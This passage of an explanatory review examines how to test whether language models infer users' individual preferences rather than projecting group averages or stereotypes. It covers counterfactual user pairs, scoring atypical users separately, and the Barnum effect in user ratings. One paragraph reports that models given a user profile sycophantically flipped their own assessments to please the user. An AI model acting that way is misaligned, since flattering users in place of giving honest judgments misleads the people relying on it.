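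Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. When given the conversation instead of the profile, all four models tested gave answers further from the group centres, and the shift was statistically significant for three of them. The comparison measured only distance from the centre, so it can't show that the answers became more accurate for these people either.

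In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, the researchers supplemented the demographic profile with short statements about the individual, drawn from the respondent's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that the statements reinforced the group stereotype, but stress that the result is preliminary and comes from a single model. The rate alone can't confirm their explanation, because it would also rise if the statements corrected errors that had pushed the answers away from both the group and the person.

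A better test would use real conversations and check whether they help the model predict how people with the same profile differ in their withheld answers.

### Stereotyped topics

A system can also infer that a user belongs to a group they never mention. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this with 14,000 artificial conversations and three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. After an introduction, the simulated user asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people. In some conversations, the user also began by stating their age, gender, race or social class.

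To see what a model had inferred, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity, as Tan and colleagues did to detect wrong answers. Each linear probe learned to identify which group, if any, a user had named in the introduction, using a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes. The researchers then applied the probe later in the conversation, after inserting an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". They also measured which group the model gave the highest probability as the ending, and asked the model questions as the user.

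When users had not stated a race, the probe classified 98.8% of Gemma's conversations with stereotypically Asian topics as coming from an Asian user, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when the user asked, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group, so direct questions are a poor way to find out what a model has inferred about a user. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, Llama's story about the user's own cultural festival included Korean street food and K-pop.

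Stating a group at the start usually reduced the effect but did not always remove it. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, the probe found the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations. Gemma was affected most. For non-binary users, for example, the probe found the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

The remedy was steering, which adds the probe's weights for a chosen group, multiplied by a constant, to the model's internal activity. Steering towards the stated group worked well, making it the most likely ending in over 77% of conversations for every group. If the constant was too large, the model answered with only the group's name. When the user had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" worked much less well, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

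The probe results don't prove that a model has a settled belief about the user, because a probe may partly detect that the conversation is about Asian food. The changes in the models' answers are better evidence, but they were smaller and less consistent. The study used artificial users and measured inferred identity, not preferences. It still suggests how an adviser could apply a stereotype about Mara even if her profile left out her age, gender and job.

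Instructing a model to ignore demographics may not prevent stereotyping. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such instructions sometimes increased stereotyping, and that suppressing a targeted internal signal worked at least as well. The kind of cue also matters. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. A system that passes a test with one of these cues may still stereotype users when given another.

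Stereotypes account for only part of what models assume about users without evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 artificial users and set them six tasks, such as choosing a gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model judged the claims they made about the users and, on average, classified 10.5% as stereotypes and 31.1% as inventions with no basis in the facts. The tasks made some inventions unavoidable, since a person's job and hobbies don't reveal what their apartment looks like. The share of unsupported claims was lower for users who defied stereotypes (37.0%) than for users who fitted them (44.8%). But this measure counts claims that lack evidence, not claims that are false, so the guesses about users who defied stereotypes could still have been wrong more often.

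## Tests with atypical users and counterfactual pairs

Because most users are fairly typical, a system that assumes everyone has the population's average preferences can have a low average error while badly misjudging atypical users like Mara. A tester can expose this problem by scoring users with extreme preferences separately, or by changing one preference in a user's description and checking whether the inferred preference changes to match.

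### Scoring the extremes separately

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, scored the extremes separately in a study of personality. Their data came from 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts and taken a test of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Four language models read each user's posts, about 870 words on average, and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers converted the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for each trait and compared it with the user's own score.

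They also ran each model without any posts, which shows the model default. As a population baseline, they drew scores at random from the norms of an internet sample of over 130,000 people. These are some of the results for openness when the models answered one item at a time:

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random draw from population norms | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, no posts | 0.58 |
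| GPT-4, with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B, with posts | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B, no posts | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no posts | 0.47 |

GPT-4 clearly beat the population baseline, and the posts reduced its error. But two much smaller models did slightly better without any text from the user. The baseline is also easy to beat because it draws scores at random, which adds error. If the users' scores had followed the same normal distribution as the draws, always predicting the mean would have reduced the baseline's error by about 29%, to 0.48. The reduction for these users would probably have been smaller, since their openness scores were unusually high, with a median of 4.25.

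GPT-4's overall error was 0.50, but it varied widely with users' openness. It was about 1.1 for the quarter of users with the lowest openness, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. For the lowest quarter, GPT-4 did worse than the random draws.

A system that gave everyone the same high score would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the three groups have average openness scores of 3.5, 4.25 and 4.8. A constant prediction of 4.6 would then have errors of about 1.1, 0.35 and 0.2, and an overall error of 0.50. GPT-4's predictions did vary somewhat with the posts, so a constant score can't be the whole explanation. But the example shows that a system can have an overall error of 0.50 without using any information about the individual.

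Repeating the questions would not have revealed the problem. Di Cursi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, ran the main experiments five times, and got nearly identical results.

When GPT-4 answered the whole questionnaire in one prompt, the posts did improve its predictions of agreeableness, especially for users with low scores. But no model predicted every trait well at both extremes, and giving GPT-4 longer extracts from a user's posts did not reliably reduce its error.

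In another experiment, the researchers replaced the posts in the prompt with each user's true trait scores. GPT-4 then beat the baselines at both extremes on extraversion and neuroticism, and less clearly on the other traits. The three smaller models still tended to give answers close to the baselines at one extreme or the other. Missing evidence can't explain all of the smaller models' errors, because the prompt contained the correct scores.

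The study is small, with only about 31 people in each outer quarter, and it tests old models (GPT-4, from 2023, and others with 7 or 8 billion parameters). The exact errors are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but scoring each part of the distribution separately works with any model.

### How much error to expect at the extremes

A larger error at the extremes does not prove that a system ignores evidence, because justified shrinkage has the same effect. In the earlier example, people's true values average 40 with a standard deviation of 15. If the values follow a normal distribution, the highest quarter averages about 59. An adviser that gives its cues the correct weight w will underestimate these people by (1 − w) × 19 points on average:

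| Independent cues | w | Average underestimate in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 3.8 |

An underestimate of 15 points is therefore reasonable after one cue and a fault after sixteen.

The direction of each error matters too. Estimates that are too high for the lowest quarter and too low for the highest suggest that the model pulls estimates towards the average. Estimates that are too high for both suggest that the model's default is too high. Di Cursi and colleagues report average absolute errors, which do not distinguish between these cases.

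Noise in people's answers can also make accurate predictions look wrong. Someone may fall into the highest quarter partly because of an unusually high answer that day. If the stable share is 61.2%, as Ahn and colleagues found in Twin-2K-500, people who answer 30 points above the average would be only about 18 points above it on a second occasion. A system that correctly predicted the 18 would seem to underestimate them by 12. A tester can avoid this by using one set of answers to sort people into groups and another to score the predictions.

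Sorting people by a single trait is simple, but it can miss users whose combination of preferences is atypical. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalised reward models, uses a support rate, which is how often other users agree with a person's choices between pairs of answers. If other users would on average make four of Mara's ten choices, her support rate is 0.4. In one of its datasets, *PAFO* treats the 15% of users with the lowest rates as a minority and scores them separately. Its users are simulated, but the calculation would also work for real people.

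### Recent tests with real users

*PrivacySIM* (2026) tests how well language models predict people's decisions about privacy. It groups users partly by how strict their privacy attitudes are. When the models had no information about these attitudes, they were most accurate for users in the middle and least accurate for two of the groups with strict attitudes. The researchers attribute this to the models falling back on an "average user", who is less restrictive than the people in these two groups. Information about a user's attitudes was therefore especially important for predicting the strict groups.

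The same problem can appear in clinical questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) compares simulated answers with those of real adults. GPT-4o's overall error was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for random answers. But on a rating scale for ADHD symptoms, both models tested were more accurate for people with low scores, who are presumably closer to the general population. On the attention-to-detail part of an autism questionnaire, GPT-4o's error was 0.44, higher than the 0.40 for random answers. Depending on the questionnaire, 77% to 87% of the answers were the same in two runs.

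There is also evidence that a system can serve unusual groups as well as common ones. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to individual users. Its developers tested it on PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, after sorting the users into groups of very unequal size. The model's accuracy was 65.32% over all test cases and 65.21% when every group counted equally. The second figure would have been much lower if the model had done well on the large groups and badly on most of the small ones.

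This result is encouraging, but an average over groups could hide one group with poor results. It also doesn't show how well the model predicts people who are unusual within their own group. The model might predict Mara's group well on average and still misjudge her more than any other member.

### Counterfactual user pairs and the response slope

A counterfactual user pair consists of two user descriptions that are identical except for one stated or shown preference. Suppose a tester copies Mara's description and changes one sentence to create Lena. Both are 29-year-old finance consultants with the same two job offers, the same hobbies and the same rent. Mara's description puts her preference for free time over salary at 80, and Lena's puts hers at 20. The response slope measures how far the inference follows this change:

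response slope = change in inferred value / change in stated value

A slope of 0 means that the adviser projects the same value onto both users, and a slope of 1 means that its estimates track the stated preference. The stated values differ by 60 points, so five possible advisers would have these slopes:

| Adviser | Estimate for Mara | Estimate for Lena | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects the average | 40 | 40 | 0 |
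| Follows the statement weakly | 52 | 34 | 0.3 |
| Tracks the statement | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Tracks it, but 15 points too low | 65 | 5 | 1 |
| Overreacts to it | 98 | 2 | 1.6 |

An adviser that projects a stereotype of finance consultants would also have a slope of 0, because both women have the same job. It might return 25 for each of them. All five advisers could pass a paraphrase test.

The earlier formula for an adviser's error explains why this test can detect a bias that rewording misses. Leaving wording errors aside, each estimate is the true value plus the bias. Dividing the difference between the two estimates by the difference between the true values gives:

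response slope = 1 + change in bias / change in true value

The adviser that projects the average has a bias of −40 for Mara and +20 for Lena. From Lena to Mara, the bias changes by −60 while the true value changes by 60, so the slope is 1 − 1, or 0. A bias that is the same for both users cancels out, which is why the adviser that is always 15 points too low still has a slope of 1. The tester should therefore also compare each estimate with the stated value.

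The tester needs no participants because Lena values free time at 20 by construction, so the test takes little more effort than a paraphrase test. However, a single pair can be misleading if the estimates are noisy. With a variance of 230 across wordings, as in System B, one estimate for each woman gives a slope with a standard deviation of about 0.36. Averaging over five independent wordings for each woman reduces this to 0.16. Using several different pairs would reduce it further and show whether the result depends on Mara's particular description.

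A slope of 1 is the right target only when the descriptions make the preference clear. Suppose neither description states a preference, but Mara's contains one remark that suggests 80 and Lena's contains one that suggests 20. With the earlier weight of 0.2 for a single cue, the correct estimates are 48 and 36, and the correct slope is 0.2. If sixteen independent cues differ between the descriptions, the correct slope is 0.8.

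The tester can use the same pair to check whether the adviser's other estimates stay the same. If Lena's stated love of money also raises the adviser's estimate of her interest in travel, the adviser may be replacing her whole description with a stereotype of ambitious people. Some of these changes may be justified, because real preferences are related.

Repeating the pair with several job titles is also useful, because Liu and colleagues showed with incongruous personas that a model can make less use of a stated view when it clashes with the person's group label. An adviser might therefore have a slope of 0.9 for two teachers and 0.5 for two finance consultants. A counterfactual pair identifies a particular preference that affects the model's predictions, whereas Ahn and colleagues' shuffle test shows only that predictions depend on something about the person.

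### Earlier tests that require an answer to change

Software testers used counterfactual pairs before researchers applied them to preference inference. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software, and applied it to commercial services that rate how positive a text is. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the rating, such as replacing the place name in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the rating in a known way, such as adding "You are lame." to the tweet. Testers can run both without knowing the correct rating of the original tweet.

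Google's service failed 20.8% of the tests that changed a place name and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. Microsoft's failed 7.0% and 0.8%, respectively. However, a service that gave every tweet the same rating would have passed both kinds of test. The test with negative phrases counted a failure only if the rating became more positive by more than 0.1, so an unchanged rating passed. A directional test for preferences should therefore require a minimum change, which a tester can express as a response slope.

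Other CheckList tests change the input and require a specific new answer. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but not if "Turkey" replaces "England" in only one of them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two language models that identified duplicate questions with about 91% accuracy on a standard dataset. The models failed 35.1% and 30.1% of the tests that changed a name in one question.

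Researchers who study image classifiers call the same fault excessive invariance. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the part of almost any image that determined its class without changing the network's internal activity.

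Developers often train a classifier to give the same answer when an image changes by less than a set amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that this training can make the classifier more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. The researchers turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and classifiers with too much invariance still labelled it a 3. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly after any change below the limit, assuming that such changes never altered the true label. On images that the researchers had altered by hand within the limit, it agreed with human judges only 12% of the time.

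A small change in pixels can greatly change an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always matches meaning is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A small edit to text can also reverse its meaning, as when "I would give up my Fridays for that salary" becomes "I wouldn't give up my Fridays for that salary."

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) extended the result to language models. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when the input is altered but keeps its meaning, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. In two language tasks, standard training against fickle errors could make a model more vulnerable to obstinate ones, so they trained models on both kinds of example.

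These experiments used deliberate attacks on older and simpler systems, so they are only indirect evidence about advisers. They do suggest that developers who train a model to be consistent across paraphrases of Mara's description should also train it on Lena's description, which has a different correct answer.

### Separating values from surface preferences

A counterfactual pair changes one preference at a time, but in real records, what someone values often occurs together with something incidental. Suppose Mara has accepted three jobs, all with short hours and all at start-ups. Her choices fit a preference for free time and a preference for start-ups equally well. To find out which one an adviser has inferred, a tester can ask it to choose for her between a job with short hours at a bank and one with long hours at a start-up.

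*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a large test. The test combines 11 deep values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm, with 20 kinds of surface preference, such as how often an AI agent gives feedback. The choices cover eight areas, including health care, finance and law.

Each trial has two steps:

1. The model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In one trial, the user always prefers an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback to an agent that corrects past errors and gives little feedback.
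2. The model predicts the user's next choice after the benchmark swaps the surface features. One agent now avoids harm but gives little feedback, and the other corrects errors and gives frequent feedback.

Choosing the agent that avoids harm follows the deep value, and choosing the one with frequent feedback follows the surface preference. The Deep Value Generalization Rate is the share of predictions that follow the deep value.

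Human participants checked the material in three ways. First, they rated whether the preferences were deep or shallow. After the researchers selected the best surface preferences, these ratings matched the intended categories 90% of the time. Second, participants learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted which of two agents the user would choose. They picked the intended agent in 91% of 200 trials. Third, they matched descriptions of agents to combinations of value and surface preference with 98% accuracy.

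Across 104,725 usable predictions from nine models, the overall rate was 0.30, and the models followed the surface preference in the other 70% of cases. Every model was below 0.50, the rate for random guessing, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples did not help, as the rate was about 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. This is expected, because each additional example repeats the same combination and can't show which part matters to the user.

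The rate varied by value. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. In three of five comparisons between models from the same family, the smaller model had a higher rate than the larger one. Different models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions on average, so asking a second model would often have confirmed the first one's choice.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told the models to base their predictions on the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences. This raised the overall rate only to 0.33. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

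The models did much better when the researchers told them which value the user preferred. In a repeat of the second human check with this information added, the models chose the intended agent 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than the human participants. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer the value behind a pattern of choices.

The difference between 0.953 and 0.30 exaggerates this difficulty. In the easier task, the options kept their original combinations, and the models had not seen a series of choices that suggested a competing surface preference. The score of 0.953 shows that the models could recognise a stated value in an option, but they might not have followed that value if the surface feature had pointed to the other option. A fairer comparison would state the value and use the swapped options.

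The user's earlier choices also support both explanations equally, so they do not determine a correct prediction, and a low rate is not the same as a high error rate. Someone who always chose frequent feedback might care more about feedback than about how an agent handles mistakes. None of the human checks used the main task, so we do not know how often people would follow the value. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the 0.30 itself. The nine models are also no longer current.

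The benchmark is still good evidence that models can systematically prefer one explanation when the data support two. An adviser with this tendency might keep recommending start-ups to Mara. More choices from the same record would not correct this unless they included a start-up with long hours or another type of employer with short hours.

### Problems with invented users

Counterfactual pairs are easy to make because the tester can invent the users, but invented users may be stereotypes. If a language model writes Lena's description, it might give her a sports car and an interest in investing as well as a preference for money. An adviser could then distinguish her from Mara by the car and still appear to have tracked the stated preference.

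Models are likely to make such additions because, as Chen and colleagues found, they exaggerate how closely people's characteristics and opinions are correlated. It is safer to start with a real person's description, with permission, and change one sentence by hand.

Some researchers design invented users so that stereotypes are less helpful. Sun and colleagues used equal numbers of users who fitted stereotypes, defied them or were neutral. *APM* (2026) tests whether models adapt to preferences about tone, length and formality. It goes further by pairing users' characteristics with preferences at random, so a lawyer is no more likely to want formal answers than anyone else. The model has to learn the preference from earlier conversations, and a model that doesn't adjust to the user has an expected score of zero.

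Random links between characteristics and preferences make the test less realistic, because real characteristics do carry some information about preferences. An adviser that sensibly used a group average until it had better evidence would gain nothing from it in this test. *APM* is therefore better for testing whether a system learns from conversations than for predicting how accurate it will be for real users.

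Invented descriptions also tend to state preferences more plainly than people do. An adviser may follow "I value free time far more than salary" perfectly and still miss the same preference when it is only implied across a year of messages. *Know It, Act on It* offers a way to measure this difference by embedding each of 1,000 preferences in three versions of a conversation and using the same test questions for all three. For example, in one version a user says they get hay fever every spring. In another, the user never mentions an allergy but describes sneezing on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that will not make them sleepy.

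A tester could build Mara and Lena in the same way. In the plain version, each states her preference. In the harder version, Mara mentions turning down a Saturday shift and planning a week without her laptop, while Lena mentions asking for the shift and comparing bonuses. If the slope is close to 1 in the plain version and close to 0 in the harder one, the adviser can use a stated preference but fails to infer one from behaviour.

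### Reacting too strongly

A system can also give a preference too much weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) describes a user with severe social anxiety who can accept only private one-to-one sessions. She once said she would prefer a female practitioner "if possible", and she now urgently needs a dermatologist. An assistant that searches mainly for female doctors recalls her preference correctly but ranks it above both the urgency and her requirement for private sessions.

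A tester can detect this kind of error from the response slope by varying the strength of the preference. Suppose Mara's description puts her value at 50 and Lena's description puts hers at 45. If the adviser returns 80 for Mara and 20 for Lena, it has treated a slight difference of 5 points as a decisive one of 60, so its slope is 12.

In other cases, the answer should ignore the preference. In another *PersEvalBench* case, a user who refuses to see tribute bands is choosing a restaurant for their parents' anniversary. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests such cases by labelling each of a user's preferences as one to apply or suppress, depending on the question and on who will receive the answer. A model that applied every preference would get only the first kind right.

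A strong response to a changed preference can therefore be a fault. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines sycophancy in models given a user profile. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite position. This was evidence that the models adjusted their own assessments to please the user, although the same result would be close to perfect tracking if the task were to predict what the user would like.

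The test should therefore also include questions whose answers do not depend on what Mara and Lena value. The adviser's estimates of how much the two women value free time should differ by about 60 points, but its calculation of what the better-paid job would pay after tax should be the same for both.

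## What users say about the values inferred for them

Counterfactual pairs can show that an adviser responds to a stated preference, but not that it has correctly inferred a real user's preferences. The simplest way to check is to show users the inference and ask whether it is right. If Mara sees that the adviser has put her preference for free time at 40, she can say that this is far too low. But people often agree with descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and some psychologists doubt that people have settled preferences to compare an inference against.

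### A month of chats and a value survey

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied how people judge the values that a language model infers from their casual conversations. The 20 participants, all in their twenties, chatted for several weeks with a chatbot called Day and sent it 159 messages on average. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, with no mention of values.

Participants also answered a 57-question survey based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It covers 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature, with three questions on each. A language model then answered the same questions for each participant, using their chats as evidence.

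On the survey's six-point scale, the model gave the participant's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between the model's value scores and the participants' was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. The results don't include a baseline that predicts the average answer to each item, so it is unclear how much of that agreement reflects what people generally value.

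The figures for single values give some indication. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Value | Predictions within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Three quarters of the predictions for self-direction of thought (the freedom to develop one's own ideas) were close to the participants' own answers, but the agreement was no better than chance, which can happen when nearly everyone gives a similar answer. The predictions for humility were close less often but showed much more agreement beyond chance.

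The participants then compared their survey chart with the model's chart without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) said the survey chart represented their values better, and five (25%) chose the model's. With so few people, the true share who would choose the model's chart could be from about 10% to 50%.

Participants sometimes chose the model's chart because they doubted their survey answers. One realised she had misread some questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more firmly if she took the survey again. The survey is therefore an imperfect standard too, though it records what people said about themselves before they saw what the model had inferred.

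One participant had answered 5 out of 6 when asked whether it was important to him that his country was secure and stable. The model gave 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, and its explanation, written in his voice, said that this was "not really something I think about". After reading this, he agreed with the model and began to doubt his own answer.

The model had treated silence as indifference, but people can care a great deal about living in a stable country and never mention it to a chatbot. Yun and colleagues describe the user's reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. If they had recorded only his final verdict, the model's score of 2 would have looked correct.

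Other participants continued to disagree with the model. One laughed at its conclusion that he didn't care about wealth, which was based partly on his mentioning a cheap kebab. Another rated her concern about being shamed at 3, while the model rated it at 6 with a stated confidence of 95%. Users can therefore reject a wrong inference, but a fluent explanation makes this harder.

### High ratings for two different profiles

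In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people to have 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash about everyday matters, such as a recent mistake or a place they would like to visit. A second model read the transcripts and scored each person on the Big Five traits. The participants then completed a standard 50-item questionnaire and rated how accurate both sets of scores were.

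Both methods received an average rating of about 4 out of 5 for every trait, but the trait scores they produced correlated only moderately, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Each method's scores therefore accounted for only 14% to 34% of the variance in the other's.

The clearest case is agreeableness, where the questionnaire and the conversational method gave significantly different average scores (p = 0.002), but participants did not rate either one as significantly more accurate (p = 0.745). People who found the questionnaire accurate also tended to find the conversational scores accurate, so the ratings may partly reflect how generously each person rates.

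Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. A system that gave all 33 people the group's average questionnaire score would also pass this test, because the averages would be identical.

All participants had the conversations first, so the order may have influenced their ratings. More seriously, nobody rated a generic profile or someone else's. Without that comparison, a rating of 4 out of 5 could mean that the model inferred users' values accurately, or that people give 4 out of 5 to most plausible descriptions of themselves.

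### The Barnum effect

There is good reason to suspect the second explanation. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and promised each a short description based on the results. A week later, each student received a typed sheet with their name on it, but all the sheets contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and a statement that the student was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

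In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) reports that 34 of the 39 students rated the description 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, with an average of about 4.3. When he read out the first statement and asked who had a similar one, every hand went up and the class laughed.

Psychologists later named this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It is the tendency to accept general descriptions as accurate accounts of one's own personality. An adviser that projects the population average onto each user can benefit from it.

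Forer's figures suggest that a user's approval may be weak evidence that an inference is right. Suppose 90% of people would rate a correct profile at least 4 out of 5, and 87% would rate a generic one that highly, as in Forer's class. In the earlier example, such a rating would raise the odds that an inference was right rather than consistently wrong from 1.33:1 to only 1.38:1.

The students were less easily convinced by individual statements. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Thirty-eight accepted that they were critical of themselves, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted only five statements and rated the description 2 out of 5, but rated the test itself 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of specific statements, so a developer learns more from asking about each inferred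 preference than from asking "How well does the assistant know you?"

People accept many of these statements because they are true, as Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later experiments. Most people do criticise themselves at times, so agreeing that they do does not show that they lack insight into themselves. In the terms of first-impression research, such a statement has normative accuracy but no distinctive accuracy. People go wrong when they treat its truth as evidence that the test has discovered something about them in particular.

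In the experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, people usually rated a description as more accurate if the researcher said it was written specifically for them, and they accepted flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Whether a computer or a person produced the description made no significant difference. In a study by Harris and Greene, people rated generic descriptions as more accurate than descriptions based on their real test results. A developer who compares two systems by users' accuracy ratings could therefore choose the less informative one.

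The effect depends on how general the description is. "You value your free time, but financial security matters to you too" would suit Mara, Jonas and Priya equally well. "You would give up your free Fridays for a higher salary" is more specific, and Mara could reject it at once. An adviser may have the same wrong estimate of 40 in both cases, so whether she notices the error depends on the wording.

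### Generic descriptions from AI

In an experiment in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people read made-up predictions about their own investing behaviour, which the researchers attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. People rated the supposed AI predictions as valid, reliable, useful and personalised, although no system had inferred anything about them. Those with a more positive attitude to AI found these predictions more convincing. Going from the lowest to the highest score on the attitude scale corresponds to an increase of about 1.4 points on a seven-point rating of validity.

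The experiment shows that people can rate empty predictions highly when they are labeled "AI", but it did not test a language model's real inferences. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media posts by people who use chatbots to tell their fortunes. Many of those who give an opinion describe the results as highly accurate. The study attributes this partly to the Barnum effect and partly to selection, since people are more likely to post about a prediction that was surprisingly accurate than about one that was wrong and unremarkable. Voluntary reviews of an assistant's memory may be unrepresentative for the same reason.

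Yun and colleagues included a useful control in another part of their study. Four AI personas answered five questions, and each participant rated every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing its source. Three of the questions were ones that the participants themselves would ask a potential friend. These are the average ratings for those questions:

| Basis of the persona's answers | Average rating |
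|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.62 |
| Randomly chosen values | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant's values | 2.27 |

The persona with random values got more than half the available points, and some participants said its answers were general enough to suit anyone. The best evidence that the chats helped is therefore the 1.13-point difference between the first and third rows. Random values are a weaker control than average ones, because a persona with the average person's values would probably have seemed more familiar and made the difference smaller.

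The ratings reflect both what a persona believes and how it talks. A model that copies Mara's favourite expressions could sound like her while recommending the wrong job. Yun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and used the interviews to separate belief from phrasing, because participants often said they agreed with an answer but would never have phrased it that way.

### Making a user's verdict informative

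A tester can separately ask users whether a description is accurate and whether it distinguishes them from other people. Dickson and Kelly report that people who were asked directly about uniqueness recognised that a generic description would fit their classmates just as well. When researchers instead had people rate how well the same description fitted themselves and people in general, many still thought it fitted them better.

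A safer test doesn't rely on users to judge what other people are like. The tester can show Mara two profiles in random order, one that the adviser inferred for her and one that gives the population's average answers, and ask her to rate both. The adviser's score is the difference between the two ratings. If it had simply assumed that Mara would give average answers, its profile would be nearly identical to the average one, and her tendency to rate generously would not raise its score.

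Users can also try to pick out their own profile from other people's. Suppose each of 100 users sees five profiles, one of which is theirs. If the system gives everybody the same profile, they can only guess, and about 20 will be right. Guessing would produce 28 or more correct choices only about 3% of the time.

The other four profiles should come from people demographically similar to Mara, as in the stricter version of the shuffle test. If hers is the only one that describes a finance consultant, she can pick it out even if the system has merely applied a stereotype to her job. The tester should also remove incidental clues. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study recognised their own phrases and details such as a fear of heights, which would identify a profile without showing that it described their values correctly.

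If Mara correctly picks out her own profile, that shows only that it fits her better than the alternatives do. She might well recognise an estimate of 48 as hers if everyone else's were 38, so the tester also needs her own figure to check its accuracy.

Some researchers have asked people to choose between their real profile and its opposite. Dickson and Kelly describe mixed results. In one study, senior and graduate students reliably identified their real personality profile, but second-year students did not. In a second experiment, second-year students succeeded, though they knew their intellectual strengths better than their personal characteristics.

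An inverted profile can be too easy to reject. In the earlier example, the average answers to the four questions were 40, 60, 90 and 10, and subtracting each from 100 gives an inverted profile of 60, 40, 10 and 90. Mara's answers were 80, 50, 90 and 15. A system that knew nothing about her and gave her the average profile would pass, because she would choose it over one describing someone who doesn't care whether a manager is honest but is eager to work unpaid overtime.

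Whatever the design, the tester should record users' own answers before showing them any inference. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment in which people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those who were told they were high in these traits later rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. If Mara reads that she cares mostly about her career before she estimates how much she values free time, her estimate is no longer independent of the adviser's.

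### Preferences that people construct when asked

A deeper objection is that the man who changed his mind about national security may have had no settled view on it. He might have made up his survey answer of 5 on the spot, and done the same when he later agreed with the model. If so, he had no fixed preference for the model to get wrong.

The fullest case for this view in AI research is *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models using annotators' choices between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether these choices express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

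In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their earlier and later answers to some questions were almost unrelated. He concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

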